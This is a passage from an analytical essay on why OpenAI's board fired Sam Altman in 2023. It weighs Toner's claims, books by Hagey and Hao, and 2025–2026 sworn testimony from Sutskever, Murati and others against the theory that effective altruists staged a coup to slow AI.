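Toner said little while the investigation was under way. She gave her fullest account on 28 May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). The host, Bilawal Sidhu, said that news coverage and posts about her had led him to expect a techno-pessimist, or "a kind of maniacal power seeker" who used safety policy as a weapon.

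Toner said Altman had for years made it hard for the board to do its job "by withholding information, misrepresenting things", and in some cases "outright lying". She gave four examples, involving ChatGPT, a startup fund, OpenAI's safety processes and a paper she had written. She said Altman always had an innocent explanation for any single incident, but that after years of this all four directors who fired him concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

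Toner said that the directors had been trying to fix this with better procedures when two executives began to describe their own experiences to them, mostly in October 2023. The executives said that they could not trust Altman, that he had created a toxic atmosphere, and that there was no point in giving him feedback because he would not change. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. According to Toner, they had since tried to play down what they told the board. She said that the directors discussed it for several weeks and decided to replace him. They told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

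This answers the complaint that the firing came out of nowhere, but only partly answers the lawyers' criticism. Someone can believe all of it and still ask why the directors didn't commission an investigation or put the allegations to Altman in writing. Toner's reason for secrecy explains why they could not easily do this before the vote, but not why they gave the staff no examples afterwards, when Altman already knew. Mowshowitz, who thought the firing justified, called this "a massive strategic blunder" and assumed that part of the reason was still hidden.

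She also said that staff supported Altman because they had heard that the company would fall apart unless he returned at once, with a board of his choosing. Some stood to make a lot of money from the coming share sale, she said, and others cared about their teams and their work. She said that people who had had bad experiences with Altman were afraid to speak up in case he stayed and retaliated.

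*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) notes that her account came just after Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said he had not known about this and was embarrassed. Jan Leike had also resigned that month, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint shows that OpenAI did have a dispute over safety, but he had opposed the board in November 2023 and called on the directors to resign.

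A few days before the podcast, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had increasingly prevented the board from upholding OpenAI's mission, as quoted in Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Australian former board member claims 'toxic culture of lying'*. They said several senior leaders had privately told them that he cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, but they now thought that self-governance could not "reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

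Toner's proposals for regulation were modest, though an accelerationist could read any call for regulation as an admission that she wanted to slow AI down. On the podcast she praised a rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order that made companies training especially advanced systems report certain information to the government. She stressed that the rule neither forbade anyone to train a model nor required official approval. She thought that plenty of AI needed no regulation and that society would adapt to many of the harms, including voice-cloning scams. She made these remarks after the firing, when she had a reputation to repair, but they are not what one would expect from someone who had sacrificed her board seat to slow AI down.

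Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did "not accept the claims" made by the two women. They repeated the lawyers' findings and added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" and consistently collegial with his managers. Commenters under Mowshowitz's post pointed out that this was weak evidence, because the question was whether Altman had misled the old board, and a chief executive who had just survived a firing could be expected to behave well towards his new directors.

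Mowshowitz also noticed how little Taylor had contradicted Toner. In a statement for the podcast, Taylor said that OpenAI was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", repeated the list of things that had not caused the firing, and cited the "over 95%" of employees who had wanted Altman back. Toner had claimed that Altman deceived the board, which was not on Taylor's list. She had not attributed the firing to product safety or the pace of development. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, was harsher in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* and doubted that the reply in The Economist was in good faith.

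### The books of 2025

Keach Hagey's reporting for *The Optimist*, based on dozens of interviews with insiders, filled in much of what Toner had left out. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the Wall Street Journal's excerpt from the book and called it the best-researched account so far. According to Hagey, Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman after Altman had promised both him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. The company lost months of work to the conflict. In Hagey's account, as in the Post's earlier one, people turned against Altman partly because of lost time.

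Sutskever then collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other misconduct, many supported by screenshots from Murati. Those documents later became evidence in court. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, listed power struggles among the causes Hagey found. In Mowshowitz's view, the firing "wasn't about EA, 'the safety people' or existential risk".

Mowshowitz was hardly neutral, since he worries about extinction from AI and had reached the same conclusion in 2023. He pasted the article into Claude, a chatbot made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and reported getting the answer that the firing was justified. One of his readers replied that almost any such prompt would get a yes. His summary is useful for Hagey's facts, but his verdict on the firing is an opinion, and Claude's answer is not further evidence for it.

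Hagey also found an early version of the coup account in Altman's circle. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* describes a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing, where Thiel, an investor and old friend of Altman's, warned him about effective altruism's influence at OpenAI. Thiel blamed Yudkowsky for convincing half the company and predicted that "the safety people" would destroy it.

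The dinner shows that the idea of an EA threat to OpenAI was circulating among Altman's friends before the firing. Thiel was not reporting a plan by the directors, and nothing in Hagey's account of their decision supports his warning, though the firing must have seemed to prove him right to anyone who had heard it. Mowshowitz suspected that such warnings helped cause the crisis by making Altman so afraid of a takeover that he tried to force Toner off the board, but this is a guess about Altman's state of mind.

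Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* also draws on sources deep inside the company, but keeps more of the ideological explanation than Hagey's book does. The two books conflict less than they seem to, because Hao explains why OpenAI was so divided and Hagey explains what the directors had been told about Altman by November 2023. People in a divided company may also be quicker to believe the worst of each other. A dispute over commercialisation had existed for years without Altman losing his job, so the incidents Hagey describes better explain why he lost it then.

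### ChatGPT's release

Toner said of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She presumably meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board. Hagey also reported that Altman had not told the board in advance. Taylor and Summers did not deny this, but replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and had built it on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months.

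This is a good answer to any charge of deliberate concealment. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) called the launch "relatively quiet". According to The Atlantic, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it was happening. Staff who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Even Mowshowitz thought the lapse was not egregious on its own. It would be more serious if a director had asked about upcoming products and Altman had kept quiet, but Toner did not say that anyone had asked.

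This was the example that made the headlines, and it is the weakest of Toner's four. It shows how little the outside directors knew about the company they were supposed to control.

### The startup fund

Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies using money from Microsoft and other partners but none from OpenAI itself. Toner said that Altman had not told the board this, although he kept describing himself as an independent director with no financial stake in OpenAI. In Hagey's account, as Al-Sibai summarised it, a director found out by chance in the summer of 2023.

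Axios reported Altman's ownership of the fund in February 2024, and OpenAI confirmed it. The company said it had put the fund in his name because it wanted to start quickly and its structure made this the easiest option, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It also said he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. Hagey reported a slightly different explanation, that the arrangement was for tax reasons. By April 2024 Altman no longer owned the fund.

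OpenAI's answer may be entirely right about what Altman stood to gain, but the directors' complaint was that he had not told them. The nonprofit's rules required a majority of its board to have no financial interest in the business, so the directors needed to know what each member owned. This is the best documented of the four incidents because OpenAI admitted the main fact. It is also the hardest to connect with effective altruism, since a museum's trustees would object just as much if they discovered that its director owned the museum's investment fund.

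### Safety approvals

Toner's third example does involve safety. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the "small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, and that the directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

She gave no details, but Hagey later reported two incidents. In the first, Altman told the directors that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. When Toner checked, she found it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* repeats this part of Hagey's account. In the second, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the breach. Hagey also described a dispute over whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the safety board's approval. During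 that dispute, Murati caught Altman misquoting OpenAI's lawyers.

There is some outside evidence that the directors were badly informed. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, found that it would readily help to plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI then showed him a supposedly safer version that behaved almost the same. Worried, he approached a board member and urged the directors to try the model themselves. A board in charge of a company's safety should not have to learn such things from a volunteer. But the directors could have asked for access to GPT-4, and Labenz could not say whether Altman had misled them.

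Taylor answered Toner only in general terms, repeating that concerns about product safety had not caused the firing. This does not address her complaint, which was about what Altman had told the board. The claim about the three enhancements is unusually easy to test, because it depends only on whether the safety board approved them. Even if Toner was right, Altman could have made an honest mistake about two approvals, but she and her colleagues thought there had been too many such mistakes.

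### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper for policymakers in which they described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman was angry about it, partly because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. The New York Times reported during the crisis that he had confronted her. Many readers took this as evidence of a fight between a safety advocate and a chief executive who wanted to move quickly.

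Toner said that the press had made far too much of the paper and that its contents had nothing to do with the firing. She said the problem was that Altman then "started lying to other board members" in an attempt to force her out. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper, but McCauley had not said this.

If the story is true, Altman had a clear reason to choose McCauley. Removing Toner would have taken four of the board's six votes, and McCauley's would have been the fourth, after those of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever was more likely to agree if he thought the decision was practically made. Afterwards the three men would have been a majority of a five-member board and could have filled the empty seats as they liked.

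The evidence is what the directors found when they compared notes. An earlier Wall Street Journal report, quoted under Mowshowitz's 2024 post, said more mildly that Altman had left "a misleading perception" that another director wanted Toner gone, wording that would also fit an accident. A commenter on the post wished the directors would publish their notes, which would help to show whether Altman had invented McCauley's opinion or only exaggerated it. Neither Taylor's statement for the podcast nor OpenAI's summary of the lawyers' findings addressed the incident.

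Mowshowitz considered this the worst of the allegations and enough on its own to require Altman's dismissal. But Toner dated the start of the trouble earlier, to late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him.

The directors may also have had a less noble motive after the incident, which was to remove Altman before he removed one of them. Miessler's guess that the board acted before Altman could fill the vacancies with friends therefore looks more plausible than the rest of his theory, because the directors did have reason to fear that. But board members in any industry can fight over control, and these directors could have wanted to win without having any opinion about how fast AI should develop.

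### Slowing AI and overseeing Altman

Claim 2 is that the directors wanted AI to develop more slowly. Toner's account is that they could not supervise Altman because they did not believe him. Either motive could lead a director worried about AI to vote against Altman, which is why people confused them so easily. But an honest chief executive who moved just as fast would have been acceptable to directors who objected to being misled, and not to directors who wanted to slow AI down.

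The board's choice of Murati and its assurance to Shear about selling OpenAI's models fit the second description better. Marcus thought the directors had sincerely wanted OpenAI to survive, because they agreed to give up their seats and take Altman back when the company would otherwise have collapsed. People determined to stop OpenAI could have held out for another week and let most of its staff leave, though some would have hesitated to hand those employees to Microsoft.

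Safety was still part of the directors' account. Some of the statements they thought were false were about safety reviews. The executives who complained to them in October said that Altman was not the right person to lead the company to AGI, which is partly a judgement about what he might do with a dangerous technology. The nonprofit board existed to keep OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, and Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company". If he was unreliable, the directors could not know whether OpenAI was safe. A reader commenting on one of Marcus's posts quoted him as saying that safety "could become a serious issue" if Altman could not be trusted.

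The lawyers' finding that the firing did not arise from concerns about "product safety" is therefore true only in a fairly strict sense. The directors do not seem to have thought that a particular product was too dangerous to sell, but they did think that they might not find out if one was. Most people would call that a concern about safety, and OpenAI's summary overstates how separate the firing was from such concerns. Still, the directors' concern was not a wish to slow AI down, because better information might equally have reassured the board and let it approve a release sooner.

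Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that several researchers had written to the directors to warn that the Q* discovery might threaten humanity. Hetzner reported that Toner rejected the idea that an advance had frightened the board, and the lawyers' finding about the pace of development also counts against it. Even if the researchers sent such a letter, the directors had already been gathering complaints about Altman for weeks and did not need it to decide.

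A better argument for the coup account is that the directors' fear of AI lowered the amount of evidence they needed to fire Altman. This argument does not claim that they fired him to slow AI down. Suppose a director thinks there is a one in three chance that the chief executive is seriously dishonest. At a company that makes accounting software, she might order an investigation and wait. If she believes he may soon control a technology that could kill everyone, she may find that risk intolerable and vote to remove him at once.

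Several facts support this. The lawyers found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him, so the directors had a choice, which is when people's wider beliefs matter most. The directors acted quickly and without a full inquiry, as people do when they think waiting is dangerous. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who thought the directors meant well, did not think the problems were severe enough to justify firing Altman, although he granted that this was not obvious. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), people close to Altman asked whether they could trust him to lead a transformative technology as well as a company, and some directors considered the complaints against him with that question in mind.

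Willison quoted the New York Times as reporting that the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had first tried to get the board to push Altman out, according to three people familiar with the attempt. So some of the people at OpenAI most worried about AI had wanted him gone well before Toner and McCauley did.

This argument is probably right to some degree about Toner and McCauley, and perhaps about Sutskever. People who had spent years thinking about catastrophic risk would be likely to consider it when judging the head of OpenAI. The argument works less well for D'Angelo, who voted the same way. It also supports very little of the original accusation. Under OpenAI's charter, the directors had to weigh the dangers of AGI, so they were doing their job if they held its chief executive to a higher standard than the head of a software company. And if fear of AI made them quicker to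 act on their distrust, the distrust was real rather than a pretext.

People with no interest in AI risk had also complained about Altman. Toner pointed out that managers at Loopt, the location-sharing start-up Altman ran in his twenties, had twice asked its board to fire him for what they called "deceptive and chaotic behavior". She also said that Y Combinator had fired him, but Graham says that Altman agreed to leave when asked to choose between it and OpenAI. If Graham is right, Toner has less evidence of a pattern, but the managers at Loopt were still not trying to slow down AGI.

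## October 2025 to May 2026: what the participants said under oath

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his early contribution at $38 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he wanted to win tens of billions of dollars in damages, reverse OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI replied that he was trying to undermine a competitor to his AI company, xAI.

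Musk's case depended partly on whether jurors trusted Altman, though he was not suing over the firing. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had said before the trial that part of it was about the witnesses' credibility. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. It therefore helped Musk if jurors thought the board had been right to dismiss Altman for a lack of candour, even though Musk's ally David Sacks had demanded in November 2023 that founders and investors replace the board.

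Sworn testimony deserves more weight than posts and interviews, because witnesses can be prosecuted for lying and have to answer questions from the other side's lawyers. But these witnesses were recalling events from two or more years earlier, and most had a reputation or an investment to protect.

### How Sutskever compiled the memo

Lawyers questioned Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces the published parts. He said that he had talked to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner about Altman, and that one or all of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought it was "most likely" D'Angelo who had asked him to prepare the 52-page document he sent the three directors. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer,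 Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination."

The safer figure for the length of Sutskever's memo on Altman is 52 pages, because lawyers treated those pages as a single exhibit. The New Yorker gave a figure of about 70 pages in April 2026. The magazine may have included a separate memo criticising Brockman that Sutskever also sent to the board, but this is a guess, because Sutskever's lawyers had not given that memo to Musk's side when Sutskever testified.

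The passages that came up in the deposition were mostly about how Altman treated his colleagues. Sutskever accused Altman of telling him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In a section called "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", he described what happened after Murati criticised Altman. In a section that did involve safety, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the safety board that reviewed new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written that Altman's conduct was reducing trust and productivity at the company. The complaint about productivity suggests that he did not want AI to arrive more slowly.

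Another passage fits the coup account even less well, because in it Sutskever criticised Altman for being too soft on Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found and lead Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with safety. Before Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, he had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. He told OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, that he did not know them precisely but thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

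The memo is strong evidence against the claim that the board's complaint about candour was a pretext. Before the firing, Sutskever had privately made much the same complaint to directors who did not need a cover story among themselves. A believer in the coup account can answer that the directors had already decided to remove Altman because of their fears about AI, and then asked for a dossier to justify it. D'Angelo, or the three directors together, did not ask for screenshots until after the conversations had started. But people who assemble a dossier as a justification normally use it. These directors withheld theirs while the staff, Microsoft and the press were demanding an example, even though producing one might have saved their board seats.

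### How much of it came from Murati

Sutskever said that most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also his only source for some of the accusations. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for creating chaos and turning people against each other. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. He had also written, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Sutskever did not check the first story with Lightcap, and he said it "didn't occur to" him to check the second with Brockman.

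Eddy asked about the other people Sutskever had named and got similar answers. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, or to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. In the memo he had suggested that the directors might talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although no new facts had changed his view.

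OpenAI's lawyer had an interest in making the memo look careless, and she largely succeeded. Her questions supported WilmerHale's criticism that the board had acted without a full inquiry. They are relevant to whether the accusations against Altman were true and whether the directors should have acted on them, but they give little support to the claim of a coup, because directors who trusted a poor source would still have believed what it told them. Murati could also give evidence in person about the episodes she had experienced herself.

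Sutskever had conflicting interests as a witness. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left in 2024, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to go easy on its chief executive, but he had also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, and had a damaging memo to defend.

### The year before the firing

Eddy asked Sutskever how long he had been considering Altman's removal. "At least a year," he said. She read him a sentence in Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article saying he had been waiting for the board to change, and he agreed it was correct. He had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". That became possible after what he called "a sequence of rapid departures".

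At the trial he said much the same. Reuters reported on 11 May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board and had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time". His deposition suggests a less organised effort. In it, he said that "planning" was the wrong word, because removing Altman had not seemed feasible, and that he compiled the screenshots after the directors asked for them.

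This testimony supports the coup account more than anything its proponents produced in 2023. One of OpenAI's founders had wanted for a year to remove Altman as chief executive. He discussed it with another executive, hid it from Altman, and acted when too few of Altman's friends remained on the board to stop him. There is a reasonable case for calling that a plot. The testimony also bears out part of Daniel Miessler's early theory, which linked the timing of the firing to the earlier departure of directors.

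Sutskever's testimony does not support the claim that effective altruists had planned to infiltrate the company. Nothing in it suggests that he arranged the departures, and he could not remember who had left or why. The dates also count against the theory that a sudden advance alarmed him. By November 2023 he had already wanted Altman removed for a year, so neither the Q* research nor the products Altman presented that month can explain why, though either might have made him more impatient.

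He had not talked often in 2023 with Toner or McCauley, the two effective altruists on the board, and he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy. He considered her October 2023 paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and he remembered that it praised Anthropic. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and said that "at least at one point" he had supported her leaving. Yet within weeks he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

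Sutskever and Toner both said that he started the process that led to Altman's removal. According to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner said in her recorded evidence that it began when Sutskever contacted her and expressed serious concerns about Altman. Their accounts contradict a suggestion that defenders of the coup account could once make, that Toner and McCauley had talked Sutskever into it. Both witnesses have reasons to slant their accounts of that autumn, but Sutskever has no reason to take the blame for starting the process.

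### Secrecy and haste

Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He said he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about Altman's removal. In 2024, Toner had given a similar reason for the secrecy.

People planning something improper act this secretly, and so do people who want to report a powerful superior. The secrecy shows that those involved feared Altman's reaction, but it would have helped them equally whether they were concerned about his honesty or the speed of his work. It also had a serious drawback, because Altman didn't know about the memo and so couldn't point out which of its stories were second-hand or wrong.

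Sutskever now thinks the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had spent a year wishing for an opportunity to remove Altman but had not prepared to use one. He told Eddy that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal, and denied Hagey's report that he had expected them to cheer.

Sutskever's change of sides had been one of the puzzles of the crisis. At the trial he said he had signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In the deposition he said he had not been concerned about losing his shares. He did not withdraw the memo in either answer, and when Molo read him its central accusation in 2025, he confirmed that he had believed it when he wrote the memo.

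### Murati's evidence

Jurors watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. By then she was running her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. She said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "No," according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

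This appears to be the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo that Sutskever had described in the memo without checking. Murati knew about it first-hand because Altman had made the statement to her. Whether her answer is right depends on what the lawyers had told him, and he might have misunderstood them. But his former deputy swore under oath that he misled her about a safety procedure, and that is harder to dismiss than a screenshot that reached the board through someone else.

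Murati described a false statement about the lawyers' advice, which is a different matter from how fast OpenAI should move. An accelerationist might say the dispute was still about speed, and the two are related, because reviews take time and a chief executive who wants to skip one is usually in a hurry. But Murati was in charge of getting OpenAI's products out, and she was hardly an advocate of slowing AI down.

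Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also said under oath that Altman undermined her and pitted executives against each other, and that the problems continued after he returned. Accelerationists had cheered his return two years earlier as a victory for speed. But according to Robertson and colleagues' summary, Murati said that after returning he did not make decisions quickly enough, avoided controversial ones altogether and told people what they wanted to hear.

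Murati also criticized the board. She said that she had wanted Altman back, that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about the firing. An executive can think both that her boss lies and that firing him without explanation will wreck the company. Her silence that week is harder to excuse, if Sutskever is right that the two of them had discussed removing Altman for a long time. She knew a good deal about the board's reasons while her colleagues were demanding to hear them.

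### Toner, McCauley and Zilis

Toner's recorded testimony lasted about an hour. Fortune quoted her as saying, "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause." The pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight by the board. She had said the same on a podcast in 2024, and repeating it under oath does not make it more true. But she had now opened her account to questions from OpenAI's lawyers, and it agreed with the testimony of Murati, who had opposed the way the board acted.

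She added that it had not surprised her to learn on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded from this that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee him. She said making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, because there is no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. She also said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

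McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, appeared nervous in her video deposition, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) described her testimony as halting at times. She said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI when she joined. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that by 2023 she worried that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the directors for the company's unusual structure to work.

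McCauley also testified about the attempt to remove Toner, in which Altman allegedly told another director that McCauley wanted Toner to go. McCauley is the best witness to what she wanted, but there is less evidence of what Altman said. When Eddy asked Sutskever what he and Altman had said to each other about Toner's leaving, Sutskever replied that he did not remember the specifics.

Law360's *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* reports that jurors heard this accusation in recorded testimony from a former director who had voted to oust Altman. Toner and McCauley had already used the phrase in The Economist in 2024, so the accusation should not count as a new and independent complaint.

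Shivon Zilis, who had left the board in March 2023 and took no part in the firing, gave testimony that supported the directors. She said the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" after OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling them. The release had been the weakest of Toner's examples. If Zilis is right, the directors complained about it at the time, not just later. She was also uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. Helion had no product yet, and she said the idea "felt super out of left field".

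None of this has much to do with effective altruism. Zilis had no known ties to the movement, but she had close ties to Musk, and his lawyers represented her. Some of her answers differed from those in her deposition. When she said that reviewing documents had reminded her of certain messages, Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered. After the firing, Zilis had sent Altman a kind text saying that she had no idea what was going on. Her evidence about ChatGPT is useful mainly because it agrees with Toner's.

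### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May, the day after Sutskever. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes his response to the charge that he "stole a charity". He answered largely that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself, through either a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla.

Molo spent more than ten minutes of the cross-examination on people who had called Altman a liar or a schemer, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. He also raised The New Yorker's article. The judge eventually wanted him to move on, and Lopatto (2026) thought everyone had got the point by then. The list of accusers is weak evidence that the accusations were true, because many of them had heard the same stories from each other or were competing with Altman. It did show that the complaint was common among people who had worked with him and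 depended little on their views about the speed of AI development.

Outside court, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Sutskever's deposition by predicting that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Mowshowitz, who quoted him, pointed out that Achiam had recently criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics, so he did not defend the company automatically. Achiam was giving his opinion of Altman as a person and did not address particular incidents in the memo.

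Satya Nadella complained that the board had never given him a clear explanation for the firing. Murati made a similar criticism, and it is difficult to defend the directors against it. They already had Sutskever's 52 pages. Even if they were protecting Murati, they could have described the startup fund, for example, without exposing her. Their failure to do so left room for other theories of the firing.

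### The talks with Anthropic

A day or two after the firing, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Palazzolo reported during the crisis, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that the board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. She wrote that the idea "didn't get very far" and that the board had by then approached at least four executives about the job.

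Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the next day, Toner told the other directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. On a later call with both Amodeis and at least one other person, he said, Anthropic's side expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks were "extremely" brief, he said, and ended because of the obstacles Anthropic had raised.

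After the transcript became public, Toner called this part of Sutskever's testimony "false" in a post on X. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes the post, in which she wrote that she was not the one who made the call with Anthropic happen and that she disagreed with his recollection that other directors had supported a merger. The article also says Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, which goes further than his testimony.

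At the trial, jurors heard her say that making Amodei chief executive had been "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, which drew on The Verge's reporting. This is consistent with her post, since a director can think an option worth considering without supporting it, and hiring Amodei was not the same as merging the companies. But her account is closer to Sutskever's than the word "false" suggests. Both say the board briefly took the idea seriously, though they disagree about who started it and how keen she was.

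This episode supports the coup account more than any other in the record. The Information notes that the Amodeis had left OpenAI over differences that included the risks of AI. Toner had ties to them through Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, and had just praised their company, Anthropic, in her paper. Within about two days of removing Altman, she and her colleagues were discussing whether to put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. If accelerationists had known all this that Sunday, they would have had a much better argument than Shear's old posts.

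A merger could also have slowed AI development by ending the competition between two of the leading developers, a step that OpenAI's charter allowed for in some circumstances.

Several facts count against the idea that the directors fired Altman to install Amodei. They first gave the job to Murati, and they also approached Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, who had no connection with Anthropic. The talks with Anthropic came when the board was losing control of the company and needed one of the very few people who could run an AI laboratory. Anthropic was also building and selling advanced models, so its chief executive would not have been an obvious choice for anyone who wanted OpenAI to stop.

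Sutskever's reaction may matter most, because he had started the move against Altman, written the case for it and cast one of the four votes, yet he "really did not want" a merger with Anthropic. If the purpose of the firing was to hand OpenAI to its rival, he did not know it. Toner may have hoped for something like this from the beginning and kept it to herself, but no witness described such a plan. The evidence fits better with directors who had no backup plan after Murati and were trying anything that might work.

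Sutskever's testimony about Toner's remark that allowing the company's destruction would be "consistent with the mission" was also unhelpful to her. In 2023 she had described the remark as a reply to a lawyer who was trying to intimidate her. Sutskever recalled executives telling the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent, and that she put it "even more directly than that". He said he would have answered that it was not consistent, although he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it might be.

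The lawyer may have spoken at the same meeting, so both accounts could be accurate. But in Sutskever's version, she sounds less like she was defending herself against a legal threat and more like she had thought about the question and was willing to accept the answer.

### What the lawyers asked about effective altruism

In the published parts of Sutskever's deposition, nobody asked him about effective altruism by name or whether he had wanted to slow AI down. Eddy came closest when she asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and whether Daniela and Dario Amodei were both at Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed most of these links, some of them vaguely. His lawyer objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time.

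Eddy then moved to Toner's paper, and later to the merger talks. She never stated a conclusion, but the order of her questions suggests one, that a director with ties to a competitor had helped to remove OpenAI's chief executive and then tried to give the company to that competitor. This resembles the coup account of 2023, with Anthropic in place of effective altruism. It is a better accusation, because a conflict of interest is an ordinary failing that directors have a duty to avoid, and Toner's friendships and past work with people around Anthropic can be established without guessing at her motives. But her conflict of interest would not explain D'Angelo's vote or Sutskever's, and the accusation does not involve slowing AI.

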